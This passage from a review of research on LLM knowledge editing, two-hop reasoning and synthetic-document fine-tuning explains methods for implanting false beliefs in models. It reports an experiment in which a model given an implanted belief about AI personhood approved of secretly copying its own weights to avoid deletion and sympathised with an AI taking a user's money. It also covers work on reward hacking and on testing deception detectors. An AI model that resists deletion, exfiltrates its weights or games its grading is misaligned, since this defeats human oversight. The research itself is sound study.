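where d is the cosine similarity between the two keys. At d = 0.8 the factor is 0.6, and as d approaches 1 it falls to zero. Prince's sibling and Prince's mother have almost the same key, because the key identifies little besides the subject. No projection can protect one of them while rewriting the other.

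Huang and colleagues also grouped edits by how close the edited fact's key was to the keys of other facts. An edit disturbed a fact that should stay the same more often when the two keys were closer. For facts that should change, a moderate distance worked best. When the keys were very close, the edit tended to pull the related facts towards one value, although they needed different ones. Updates also reached related facts more often when pretraining had already linked the two facts in the weights. As Huang and colleagues note, these are correlations across naturally occurring facts.

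Their own method raises RippleEdits scores for both kinds of fact by at least 7%. It generates the related facts with logical rules and writes them into the weights along with the edit. This is useful in practice, but it gives the model the conclusions rather than getting the model to draw them.

### Predicting which facts an edit disturbs

If overlap between vectors carries an edit to other facts, we should be able to predict which facts an edit will affect before making it. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argued that ripple effects stem mainly from correlations in a model's internal space. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tested a very simple version of this idea, called CLaRE.

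CLaRE runs the unedited model on a prompt for each fact and saves the residual-stream vector at the last token of the subject. It takes this vector from the last of the layers that causal tracing marks as important for recall. It scores a pair of facts by the cosine similarity of their vectors. The method needs no gradients or trial edit.

To check CLaRE's scores, Baser and colleagues edited facts in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with five methods and measured the effects on other facts. For each model they used 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact, drawn from a collection of 11,427 facts. They measured the total shift in the logits for the other fact's prompt and the change in the log-probability of its original answer. The rank correlation between CLaRE's scores and the observed changes ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, where 1 means a perfect ordering. GradSim, an earlier method that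 compares the full gradients of two facts, reached 0.31 to 0.69.

The product formula for a single training step suggests why overlap alone does so well. For a given edit, the size of the push is the same for every other fact, so the total shift in a fact's scores should depend only on the overlap. Whether a particular answer gains or loses also depends on that answer's output direction. Consistent with this, CLaRE predicted the total shift better than the change in the original answer, in every model and with every editing method.

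This is good evidence that shared vectors carry the disturbance, with two qualifications. First, Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of shift sizes, which tends to produce higher correlations than picking pairs at random. Second, neither measure depends on whether a change was right, so CLaRE can predict where an edit has effects, but not whether the model draws the right conclusion there. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the tower's country should shift and its height should not, but a large shift in either would count as a ripple effect under CLaRE.

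### Edited models that write freely

RippleEdits starts from edits that worked. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how many edits work at all when the model writes its own answer. They collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited the correct answers into models that had got the questions wrong. On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods averaged 38.5% on the edited questions, compared with about 96% on the usual tests of editing.

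Most of the gap comes from how those tests work. They use teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether it predicts the next token. If the model gets the first word of "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" wrong, the tester supplies "Wilhelm" anyway, and the model can still earn credit for the rest. The tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 3,000 questions, removing these aids one at a time. Each row in the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

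| Test | Fine-tuning (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Task instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Model decides where to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The largest drop comes at the last step. Edited models often gave the new answer but then kept going, repeating a name such as "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" or adding something false. One edit taught a model that Mary Kom was the first woman nominated to India's upper house of parliament. The model answered with her name, then added that she was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. It had learned to produce her name after the question, but the rest of its answer drew on what it had learned about her before the edit.

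This fits the output-level explanation, since the editing objective rewards only a short string of tokens, not what comes after it. But a model that repeats the right name has still retrieved it, so the 38.5% understates how often the new answer comes out. About 78% of ROME's answers were correct up to the point where they should have stopped. The failure is clearer after 1,000 edits made one at a time, when every method except fine-tuning was nearly useless, averaging 9.3%, while fine-tuning still scored 40.5%.

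Most claims for ROME and its successors are based on CounterFact, a benchmark that could hardly have revealed problems with longer answers. Park and Jo found that about 98% of its target answers are a single token for Llama 3. With longer targets, edits worked less well, and the decline was much steeper in diffusion models than in ordinary language models.

### Two taught facts and one question

Fine-tuning has more chances than an edit to teach a model a fact, because it can use many sentences and change every layer. It is hard to test with real facts whether the model can then draw further conclusions. A model that names the birthplace of a singer's wife may have combined two facts, who the wife is and where she was born, or its pretraining data may have stated the answer directly. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem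 by inventing both facts.

The experiment used 693 made-up chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Answering "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" requires both facts. Hay, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge between them. For 450 chains, the training data included both the separate facts and the combined question with its answer, so that the model could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings, and the two facts in a chain never appeared in the same document. The model was then tested on the combined questions for these 243 chains.

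Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts almost perfectly. When they could write out their reasoning ("The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing"), they also answered questions that combined two facts with high accuracy, though GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini. When they had to answer immediately, accuracy was 0%, no better than guessing. The two open models, Llama and Qwen, gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken at random from the other answers.

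The result changed when the facts were closer together:

- When both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document, Llama answered some of the combined questions without written reasoning. Putting facts about three other chains between them lowered accuracy, and putting in ten brought it down to chance, although the right city remained slightly more probable than a random one.
- When the facts were in the prompt, among those of ten other chains, Llama again answered some questions correctly, without any fine-tuning.
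- When only one fact was new, Llama managed about 20%. It learned, for example, that the invented Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name the creator of that language.

When two facts appear in the same training document, success is weak evidence that the model combines them. Training on a text that mentions Russ, Hay and then Showing rewards the model for predicting "Showing" when "Russ" appears earlier in the text, so it could learn a direct link between the two. The experiment with one new fact rules this out, because no training text connected Nadia with Scala's creator. Llama knew more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, averaged over 63 types of question, so a 20% success rate means that when it knew both facts, it combined them roughly a third of the time.

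### Parts that pretraining has to supply

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt propose an explanation for how a model can draw conclusions from a single new fact. In their account, fine-tuning stores the fact as a weight change in certain parts of the network, the informative components. To draw a conclusion from it, the model also needs upstream components, which turn the question into the right input for those weights, and downstream components, which turn their output into the answer. Feng and colleagues argue that models acquire these extractive structures in pretraining, before they see the new fact.

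The John Doe example from the film section shows how the components work together. When the new fact is that he lives in Tokyo, the informative components map him to Tokyo, and downstream components that already mapped Tokyo to Japanese produce the answer. When the new fact is that he is the mayor of Tokyo, upstream components first have to map the temple in the question to Tokyo.

A transformer runs through its layers once for each token, so a fact that comes first in the chain has to be stored in an earlier layer than the fact that uses its result. This would explain why Feng and colleagues got the model to make the inference about language by training only the early layers, and the one about the mayor by training only the late ones.

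Layer order alone doesn't explain why two invented facts fail to combine. If the order were random, about half the chains would have their facts in the right order, and accuracy would be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also imposed the order by training the facts about spouses into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the facts about birthplaces into layers 12 to 24. They then trained all layers on the combined questions, but accuracy on new chains stayed at chance level.

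### Facts that a model has to store twice

A model rarely learns in advance which step of a chain of reasoning a fact will be used for. "Hay was born in Showing" is the first step in finding the country where Hay was born, but the second step in finding where Russ's spouse, Hay, was born. A program could look up both steps in one table of facts. A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can't return to an earlier layer, so it may need one copy of the table in its lower layers and another in its higher layers.

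Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* by measuring how much information small transformers could store. With N people and R relations between them, one table of these relations takes about N × R × log₂N bits. Two copies take twice that, and memorising the answer to every two-step question takes R times as much as one table, or 17 times in their experiment. Earlier work had found that transformers store at most about 2 bits per parameter. Across model sizes, models that answered two-step questions directly came closest to this limit if they were assumed to store two copies of the table. Results for models that wrote out the intermediate step were consistent with one copy.

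The way the models generalised was consistent with this, since they could use a fact as a second step only if training had included it as one. However, probes for the bridge person found nothing. The storage estimates also rely on the limit of 2 bits per parameter, which Johnston and colleagues did not quite reproduce, as their models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on symbolic facts and two-step questions. They deliberately never used certain facts as the second step of a training question. The model then failed on new questions that needed one of those facts as the second step. It still used the same facts as first steps, and its answers to other questions were no worse.

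Karmim, Martí and colleagues extended this to ordinary English in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (June 2026). They added a friend and an enemy to each of 100,000 invented biographies and trained GPT-2 on them from scratch. The model correctly answered 97% of questions about a single fact, but only about 1% of questions that required combining facts, such as when someone's friend was born. Larger versions of GPT-2, up to 774 million parameters, did no better.

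Karmim and colleagues then added combined facts to the pretraining text for one group of people, in nine mixtures of formats. They fine-tuned on questions about three quarters of that group, then tested on questions about the remaining quarter and about a second group whose combined facts had never appeared in any form.

| Combined facts in pretraining | Remaining quarter of the first group (%) | Second group (%) |
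|---|---|---|
| None, only single facts in a database format | 1 | 1 |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2 | 2 |
| Sentences that leave the friend unnamed | 54 | 1 |
| Database entries that leave the friend unnamed | 71 | 1 |
| Sentences and database entries of both kinds | 76 | 1 |

Naming the friend in the text did not help by itself, presumably because the model could then look up the birthday by name, without having to find it for someone the text had only described. Accuracy for the second group stayed at 1–2% under all nine mixtures, and the model failed three-step questions for everyone. Karmim and colleagues conclude that pretraining must include combined facts, and that seeing them teaches the model associations for particular people rather than a general method of combining facts.

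That conclusion seems too broad. Llama first encountered Nadia Hassan-Virtanen in fine-tuning, yet it could sometimes combine her favourite language with something it already knew about that language. The two results are compatible if only the fact used in the second step needs to have been combined with others in training. Llama may well have seen the fact of who created Scala in many combinations during pretraining. In the GPT-2 experiment, however, friends always came from the same group, so a person with no combined facts also had a friend with none. The design can't show whether the person or the friend mattered, but the questions that Ye and colleagues removed suggest it was the friend.

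### A missing lookup or a missing shared vector

When a model fails to combine two facts, it may have formed the right bridge vector but have no copy of the second fact in the remaining layers. Such a failure is not evidence against the shared-representation explanation, because the taught fact reached the right vector and the problem is with a different fact. The second steps that Ye and colleagues removed are the best example, because the model could use the same bridge for other questions. The second group in the GPT-2 experiment is probably another example.

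A failure does count against a shared representation if the question never produces the bridge vector, or produces one that later layers can't use. Balesni and colleagues found signs of this. They added a training objective that rewarded Llama for representing the bridge, "Hay", in layer 10 at the end of the phrase that describes that person. Llama learned to do so for the chains in training but not for new ones. Although it had learned whom Russ married, the phrase "Russ's spouse" did not produce the representation of that person that the objective rewarded.

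Their proposed explanation is that a name has two forms inside the model. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" produces a vector suited to outputting "Hay", while training on "Hay was born in Showing" attaches the city to the vector that forms when the model reads "Hay". If the two vectors differ, the first lookup succeeds but its result can't be used to find the city. The layer experiment is consistent with this, since putting the facts in the right order would not make the two vectors alike.

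Ye and colleagues observed something similar in their symbolic model. Early in training, the logit lens could read the bridge from the middle layers in 92.1% of cases for facts that had also appeared in combined questions during training, but the model could not yet answer new combined questions. It began to answer them when different questions with the same bridge produced bridge vectors that pointed in similar directions. When Ye and colleagues then pasted a bridge vector from one question into another, the model gave the answer that matched the pasted bridge. So the information was present early, but its form varied between questions, and a fact spreads to its conclusions only when questions share that form.

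Written reasoning repairs all of these failures, so its success doesn't show which one occurred. Once the model has written "Hay", it processes the name as input, starting again from the first layer, and forms the usual vector for it.

The same distinction applies to edited facts. When an edited model can't give the profession of Prince's new sibling, it may lack a copy of that profession in the layers above the edit. That can't explain why it gets Prince's mother wrong, because that question needs only one lookup, which worked before the edit. This failure is evidence of too much sharing, since the new value has reached a question that only uses the same subject vector. The clearest failures in the output are answers such as "Steve Jobs" to the question of which college Microsoft's founder attended, where the model gives the taught name instead of something that follows from it.

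## Cakes baked at 450°F: facts implanted through synthetic documents

Editing methods such as ROME teach a model one sentence, and the model then often fails to draw the conclusions that follow from it. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) instead trains the model on thousands of texts written as if the fact were true, which together cover many of its consequences. One standard test fact is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) rather than the usual 350°F (about 175°C). In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained this way treats such a falsehood like a fact from pretraining. They checked whether the model uses the fact in other tasks, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether its internal vectors for the fact resemble those for true statements.

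### From an imagined world to 40,000 documents

The pipeline comes from Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, and has five steps.

1. The experimenter prepares a "universe context", a description of a world where the fact holds, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. In the cake version, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
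2. A language model reduces the description to a list of key facts. For each one, it suggests types of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbook chapters.
3. It turns each type into more specific ideas and writes several documents for each idea.
4. It criticises and revises every document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the description.
5. The experimenter fine-tunes a finished chat model on the documents as if they were pretraining text.

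In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, averaging about 500 tokens each, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on this mixture with LoRA, one fact at a time. They included the web pages, and a short tag at the start of each synthetic document, to stop the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact.

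Synthetic documents strengthen belief more by agreeing with the universe context than by looking realistic. Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened belief, but they later found that they had mistakenly not given the universe context to the model that wrote the first drafts. Some drafts therefore contradicted the context, and revision had been correcting them. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues then started from deliberately poor documents and improved one feature at a time. Belief rose substantially when the documents agreed with the universe context or stated the fact more directly, and much less when they looked more realistic. It made no difference whether the experts and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or missing.

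The model usually began to give the false answer after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked nearly as well for plausible facts, but not for implausible ones. One implausible fact was that programmers commonly mark code with an "ignore below" comment, which most reviewers obey. Cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered the belief rate for this fact from 80% to 50%.

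Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the total at 40,000 texts and changing the number of different prompts used to generate them, from one, which produced only paraphrases of the universe context, to 20,000. Answers to direct questions hardly changed, but models trained on the more varied documents did much better on tasks where the fact was only indirectly relevant. Rewording and reordering the invented biographies had helped in a similar way.

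### Twenty-four false facts, taught in three ways

The 24 facts fall into four classes by how strongly they conflict with what the model has already learned. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends.

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
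| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The 2024 uprising against the Assad regime in Syria failed |

The cake fact counts as egregious. Facts in the last class are the easiest to implant, because nothing in the training text contradicts them, but they are also the least informative. The researchers had picked surprising real events, so the model often rated a false version in which the event never happened as more likely than the truth. Llama therefore scored high on these facts before it was trained on them.

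Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and model editing. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) asserting the fact, and the researchers used the most convincing one. For model editing, they broke the universe context into single-sentence claims and used AlphaEdit to edit each one separately, for example by changing the best temperature for cakes from 350°F to 450°F.

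Many claims did not fit that form well. "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" does not identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the rest of the story. But a sentence that includes all the context gives a blurred key, because the vector at the end of a long subject also carries information about everything before it. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, raising the number of rewordings per claim from 2 to 100 did not consistently improve the results. AlphaEdit did poorly in nearly every comparison that follows, partly because it was designed for triples and was used here to teach a story.

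### Smart ovens and maintenance budgets

Three tests measured how widely the model applied the implanted fact. In downstream tasks, the model did work that depended on the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven. Questions about causal implications concerned a direct consequence of the fact without mentioning the fact itself, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for high temperatures. The third test required Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of an unknown quantity. For example, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

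Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, classified each answer as fitting the false version, fitting the true one, or ambiguous, and the researchers left out the ambiguous answers. The belief rate is the share of the remaining answers that fitted the false version. SDF and prompting usually led the model to use the implanted fact on all three tests, though less often for egregious facts in downstream tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed to make the model use the implanted fact.

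The judge in the Fermi test is instructed to count an answer as false only if it contains specific details of the false story, and as true only if it contains specific details of the true one. Answers with neither are treated as ambiguous and excluded from the score. A high score therefore means that when an answer included details from either story, they were usually from the false one. It doesn't show how often the fact came up, or whether it changed the estimate.

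One published example used a subtle invented fact, that traders unconsciously favour prices matching Fibonacci ratios. Asked to estimate the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance, the SDF model cited the invented research as a reason for growing demand and estimated $66 million, while the prompted and edited models each estimated about $23 million. Most of the gap came from the SDF model's assumption of 68 students per programme, compared with 20 and 25 in the other two. The SDF model mentioned the research in a suitable place but did not derive the 68 from it.

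The questions about causal implications are a stricter test of reach, because the judge usually counts an answer that omits the false story as fitting the truth. SDF did well on these too. Although the documents were all in English, belief rates were the same when the researchers asked their questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. This would not be expected if training had only made certain English phrases more likely, because an account of Roman concrete, unlike a number such as 450, is written differently in each language.

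### Scrutiny and argument

Beliefs implanted through SDF withstood challenges better than those implanted through prompting. In one test, the researchers used a system prompt to tell the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief only slightly after SDF but substantially after prompting. For example, the prompted model immediately said that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, which was the real result, while the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

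In another test, the SDF model was shown a passage containing the false fact, told that it came from a different model with some false beliefs, and asked what was wrong with it. The SDF model disputed a minor detail of the resulting abortion ban and again concluded that the amendment had passed. SDF models usually missed the falsehood in this test, except for the least plausible facts.

In the third test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the model over four turns. SDF models mostly held their position and sometimes tried to persuade Claude, while prompted models often gave way. But the debates may have been easier than this suggests. In the published Kansas exchange, Claude objected that such a narrow vote could hardly have changed the law immediately, but didn't mention that the amendment had actually lost. The universe context contained enough detail about turnout and court cases for the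 model to answer such objections from memory.

Outside evidence was more effective. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true version, belief in the implanted fact fell sharply. However, a Llama without SDF training was about as easily swayed when the search returned the false account. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how firmly SDF had implanted the fact, because the model tends to accept authoritative text in the prompt whatever it has learned.

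Longer reasoning made little difference to whether a model stuck to implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and encouraged it to look for contradictions for up to 1,200 tokens. It changed its position while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. In one transcript, it wrote that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. This is weak evidence about later models, since Qwen's training may never have rewarded it for questioning what it had learned.

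Egregious facts were much more fragile. A model taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Wang and colleagues had seen the same inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which recognised the correct law once it was shown descriptions of both the true and the false world. The probability a model assigned to the false answers in multiple-choice questions before SDF correlated at about 0.6 with the success of SDF on four of five tests. The model's own ratings of a fact's plausibility predicted success less well on three of the five.

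### Documents labelled as false

A capable model might recognise the documents as fakes and learn nothing from them. To test this, Slocum and colleagues added a sentence at the top of every document labelling it as synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Belief in the egregious facts fell, but the label had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones, even when it specified which parts were untrue. When asked, the models could easily identify the labelled documents as untrustworthy. Apparently they did not use this ability during training, or it made no difference to what they learned. The training objective does not encourage its use, since it rewards predicting the next token whether or not the document is true.

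One variant did prevent the belief. The researchers trained a model on conversations instead of documents, with a system prompt containing the false story, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to pretend it was true. Without that prompt, the trained model answered truthfully. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training changed a role-playing part of the model without affecting its ordinary answers. The model may also have learned less because it could copy the story from the prompt. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because the more specific labels in the document experiment also included a summary of the story and did not prevent the belief.

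### Two kinds of truth probe

A model could also behave as if a fact were true while representing it as false. To test for this, the researchers used truth probes, linear classifiers trained to distinguish the model's internal vectors for true statements from those for false ones.

The researchers trained the ordinary probe on 200 statements, unrelated to the implanted facts, that put people, companies, plants and so on in the right or wrong category. The probe read the vector at the last token in layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers applied it to multiple-choice questions about the implanted facts, each followed by either the true or the false answer. After SDF, the probe usually classified the false answer as true and the true one as false, except for the most egregious facts.

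Prompting had nearly the same effect on the probe, although prompted models soon abandoned the fact under pressure. So if this probe classifies a false fact as true, that is not good evidence of a lasting belief. The last token in these questions is just the letter of an answer, and the vector there may partly reflect whether that letter matches the one the model would have chosen. However, a system prompt that warned of false training lowered the probe's score much more for prompted facts than for facts implanted through documents.

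The adversarial probe is a harder test, because its training data include implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic documents to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in one Llama 3.1 8B model, and also included 20 facts in the test that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. This procedure has a good chance of finding any single direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths in general. The implanted true facts are a control, because without them the probe could succeed merely by detecting that a fact came from recent synthetic training.

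It picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those from after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five from just before it. SDF had therefore changed the vectors enough to fool a probe trained on ordinary statements, but in most cases they could still be told apart from the vectors of true facts.

This doesn't prove that the model still represents the implanted facts as false. The researchers broke down a similar probe into features, directions that respond to recognisable kinds of text. Some responded to false claims and conspiracy theories, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than web pages do, so the probe may have detected how the documents presented the fact rather than whether the model rejected it. Nor do the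 facts the probe missed prove that the model accepted them, because a linear probe can't detect a difference that no single direction captures. An 8-billion-parameter model holding 40 implanted facts may also differ from a much larger one holding a single fact.

### What "belief" means here

Wang and colleagues loosely define believing a fact as behaving consistently with it in a wide range of contexts, and they leave open whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense. Slocum and colleagues measure how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. Both approaches allow for degrees of belief and apply whether or not the model has anything like conviction.

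*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out a problem with using SDF to produce models with known false beliefs for testing lie detectors. Checking whether SDF has worked requires the same methods as checking whether any model believes anything, so researchers still can't be sure that the model holds the false belief. The model might be playing the part of someone from the imagined world, or might hold the belief only in some contexts.

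The evidence against the role-play objection is stronger than the evidence against the second objection. Slocum and colleagues told an untrained Llama to pretend that the false facts were true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. It often dropped the pretence, while the SDF models kept to their subtle and pre-cutoff facts. This rules out a pretence that the model gives up when the stakes rise, but not one so ingrained that nothing in the tests disturbs it. The second objection is harder to dismiss because the model that used the inverse cube law also called it false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that using SDF to link a fact to a tag in the prompt also weakens it, as such facts withstood push-back less well than facts taught by ordinary SDF.

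### How far an implanted belief reaches

The universe context already contains many consequences of a fact, so a model can do well on related questions by recalling the documents. A better test of spread uses statements that the fact makes more likely but that don't restate it. For example, if astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, school science curricula are more likely to have changed in 2025.

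One small experiment used a truth probe to track such neighbouring beliefs in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The probe gives each statement a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the model represents it as true. The table shows the average change in score after SDF, with 20 neighbouring statements for each fact.

| Implanted fact | 3B: fact | 3B: neighbours | 8B: fact | 8B: neighbours |
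|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice on baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Arithmetic depends on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the smaller model, neighbouring beliefs moved in the expected direction for all three facts, but so did some unrelated beliefs that should not have changed. In the larger model, unrelated beliefs mostly stayed the same, and neighbouring beliefs rose for only one fact. The cake result is the most informative, because belief in the fact itself changed a lot in the 8B model while neighbouring beliefs barely changed. SDF also weakened the distinction between plain truths and plain falsehoods. In the 8B model, the gap between their average scores shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on neutral dialogues did not shrink the gap, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced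 it to 0.75, so false content may not be the only cause.

A 2026 experiment tested whether an implanted belief changes a model's behaviour. The researcher trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents about an invented research consortium, which concludes in 2027 that AI agents that work for long periods and keep a persistent memory are moral persons. The model scored high on Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief. The researcher also asked it 50 questions about an AI that had taken money from its user because it resented unpaid work. The share of answers sympathetic to the AI rose from almost none to 38%. Putting a description of the invented world in the prompt of a Qwen model that hadn't been trained on the documents raised the share even more.

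The results of longer simulated conversations were mixed. When an interviewer asked about AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person, even though the invented report was about other systems. It also approved of secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. But in five workplace scenarios, including one where it had to delete a long-running AI system, it behaved much like the original model. In another scenario, it invented calls to software tools, which obscured any effect of the belief. Each model had only four or five conversations per scenario, so small effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

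A cue from the documents seemed to bring out the belief. When a user asked about deleting an annoying language model, the trained model raised no moral objection. Once the user added that the annoying model was a "long-horizon agent", the trained model recalled the consortium's findings and reasoned that deletion might resemble ending a person's life. This looks like the retrieval failures in models taught invented capitals. It also casts doubt on the high belief scores, because the test questions often contained the phrase "long-horizon".

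Practitioners who use SDF to build models for safety testing report the same difficulty. Their models answer direct questions about the implanted fact correctly but ignore it while working on a task. They got better results by writing documents closer to the task. For example, if the task is to rewrite a program in TypeScript, a general document about European regulators preferring cautious programming may do nothing, while one about what those regulators require of TypeScript programs can help. Putting the test prompts at the start of the training documents worked best, but it badly damaged some models' ability to hold a conversation. Success with such tailored documents shows that the model can link a fact to a particular setting, but it is poor evidence that the model would use the fact in settings the documents weren't tailored to.

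*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar limit. Training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of a model's answers to directly related questions, but not to loosely related ones, and didn't affect downstream tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views did affect a downstream task, a test of gender bias. The findings about documents conflict less with Slocum and colleagues' results than they first appear to, because code for a smart oven needs a temperature, which is the implanted fact, while a downstream task may have nothing to do with factory farming.

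Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether an implanted belief can control what a model learns later. Models that learn to reward hack (get high scores by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) can also become misaligned in unrelated ways. Telling the model during that training that such exploits are acceptable prevents this. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent it in advance, using synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models described reward hacking favourably and approved more of their own exploits, but they still became broadly misaligned after learning to reward hack. In other tests, SDF predictably steered later learning when it added a new association, but not when it had to override an old one. Here, the documents changed what the models said about reward hacking but did not remove its link to misalignment.

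## Codenamed cities: fine-tuning that adds a single vector

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) taught GPT-3.5 a fact without ever stating it, whereas synthetic documents state the fact repeatedly, along with many of its consequences. The model was fine-tuned on statements about a place called City 50337, for example that it is 16,900 km from Sydney. Afterwards, the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, and could answer other questions about it. This is hard to explain at the level of outputs, because training never rewarded "Paris" as the name of that city. Later work on a smaller model suggests that fine-tuning adds a single vector that later layers can already use.

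### Naming a city from its distances

The model learned five codenames at once, for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each training example gave the distance or compass direction between a codenamed city and another place. Treutlein and colleagues used known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a nearby city couldn't reveal the location. They also added random errors of up to 200 km, so that the distances wouldn't match any the model had memorised. One distance places a city on a circle, two usually leave two candidates, and a third distinguishes between them. Identifying a city therefore required combining several of the 25,225 examples.

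Ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average. When they had to pick a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from nearby countries, they gave the right food an average probability of 57%. GPT-4 did better.

The system prompt made the task easier by telling the model that a company had given real cities numeric codes and that it had access to their names. The cities' fame also helped. When the hidden city was Ankara, the fine-tuned models answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. But fame alone can't explain the main result, because the models answered "Paris" more often for Paris's codename than for codenames in general.

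A second task trained the model on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with random six-letter names. The model could then write a correct definition for most of the simplest ones, such as x + 14, but did poorly on functions that combined multiplication and addition. It could also work out an input from an output, although training had always given the input first. Models trained on "A is B" usually fail at this kind of reversal. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model succeeded here because it had already learned how to invert such functions in pretraining.

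### Reasoning that isn't in the prompt

This kind of generalisation is called out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, none of which appears in the prompt or the model's output. The reasoning can happen while the model processes the prompt, for example when it combines two facts without writing out the intermediate step. In cases like the codenamed cities, some of it arguably happens during training.

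The term comes from *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023), which reported an earlier experiment with invented chatbots. In one description used for training, a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. The experiment tested whether GPT-3 would reply in German when told to answer an English question as Pangolin, without having seen an example. After training on 300 identical copies of each chatbot's description, the model did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. With 300 paraphrases instead, it reached 17%. Pangolin's rule was written in the training text, whereas the model had to infer the fact about each codenamed city as well as use it.

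Treutlein and colleagues think the model infers the city during fine-tuning rather than working it out from remembered distances each time someone asks. When they put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, it did no better than the baseline at naming the city or answering questions about it. Fine-tuning used far more examples, 5,045 per city, but increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 hardly helped.

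### One layer, forty vectors

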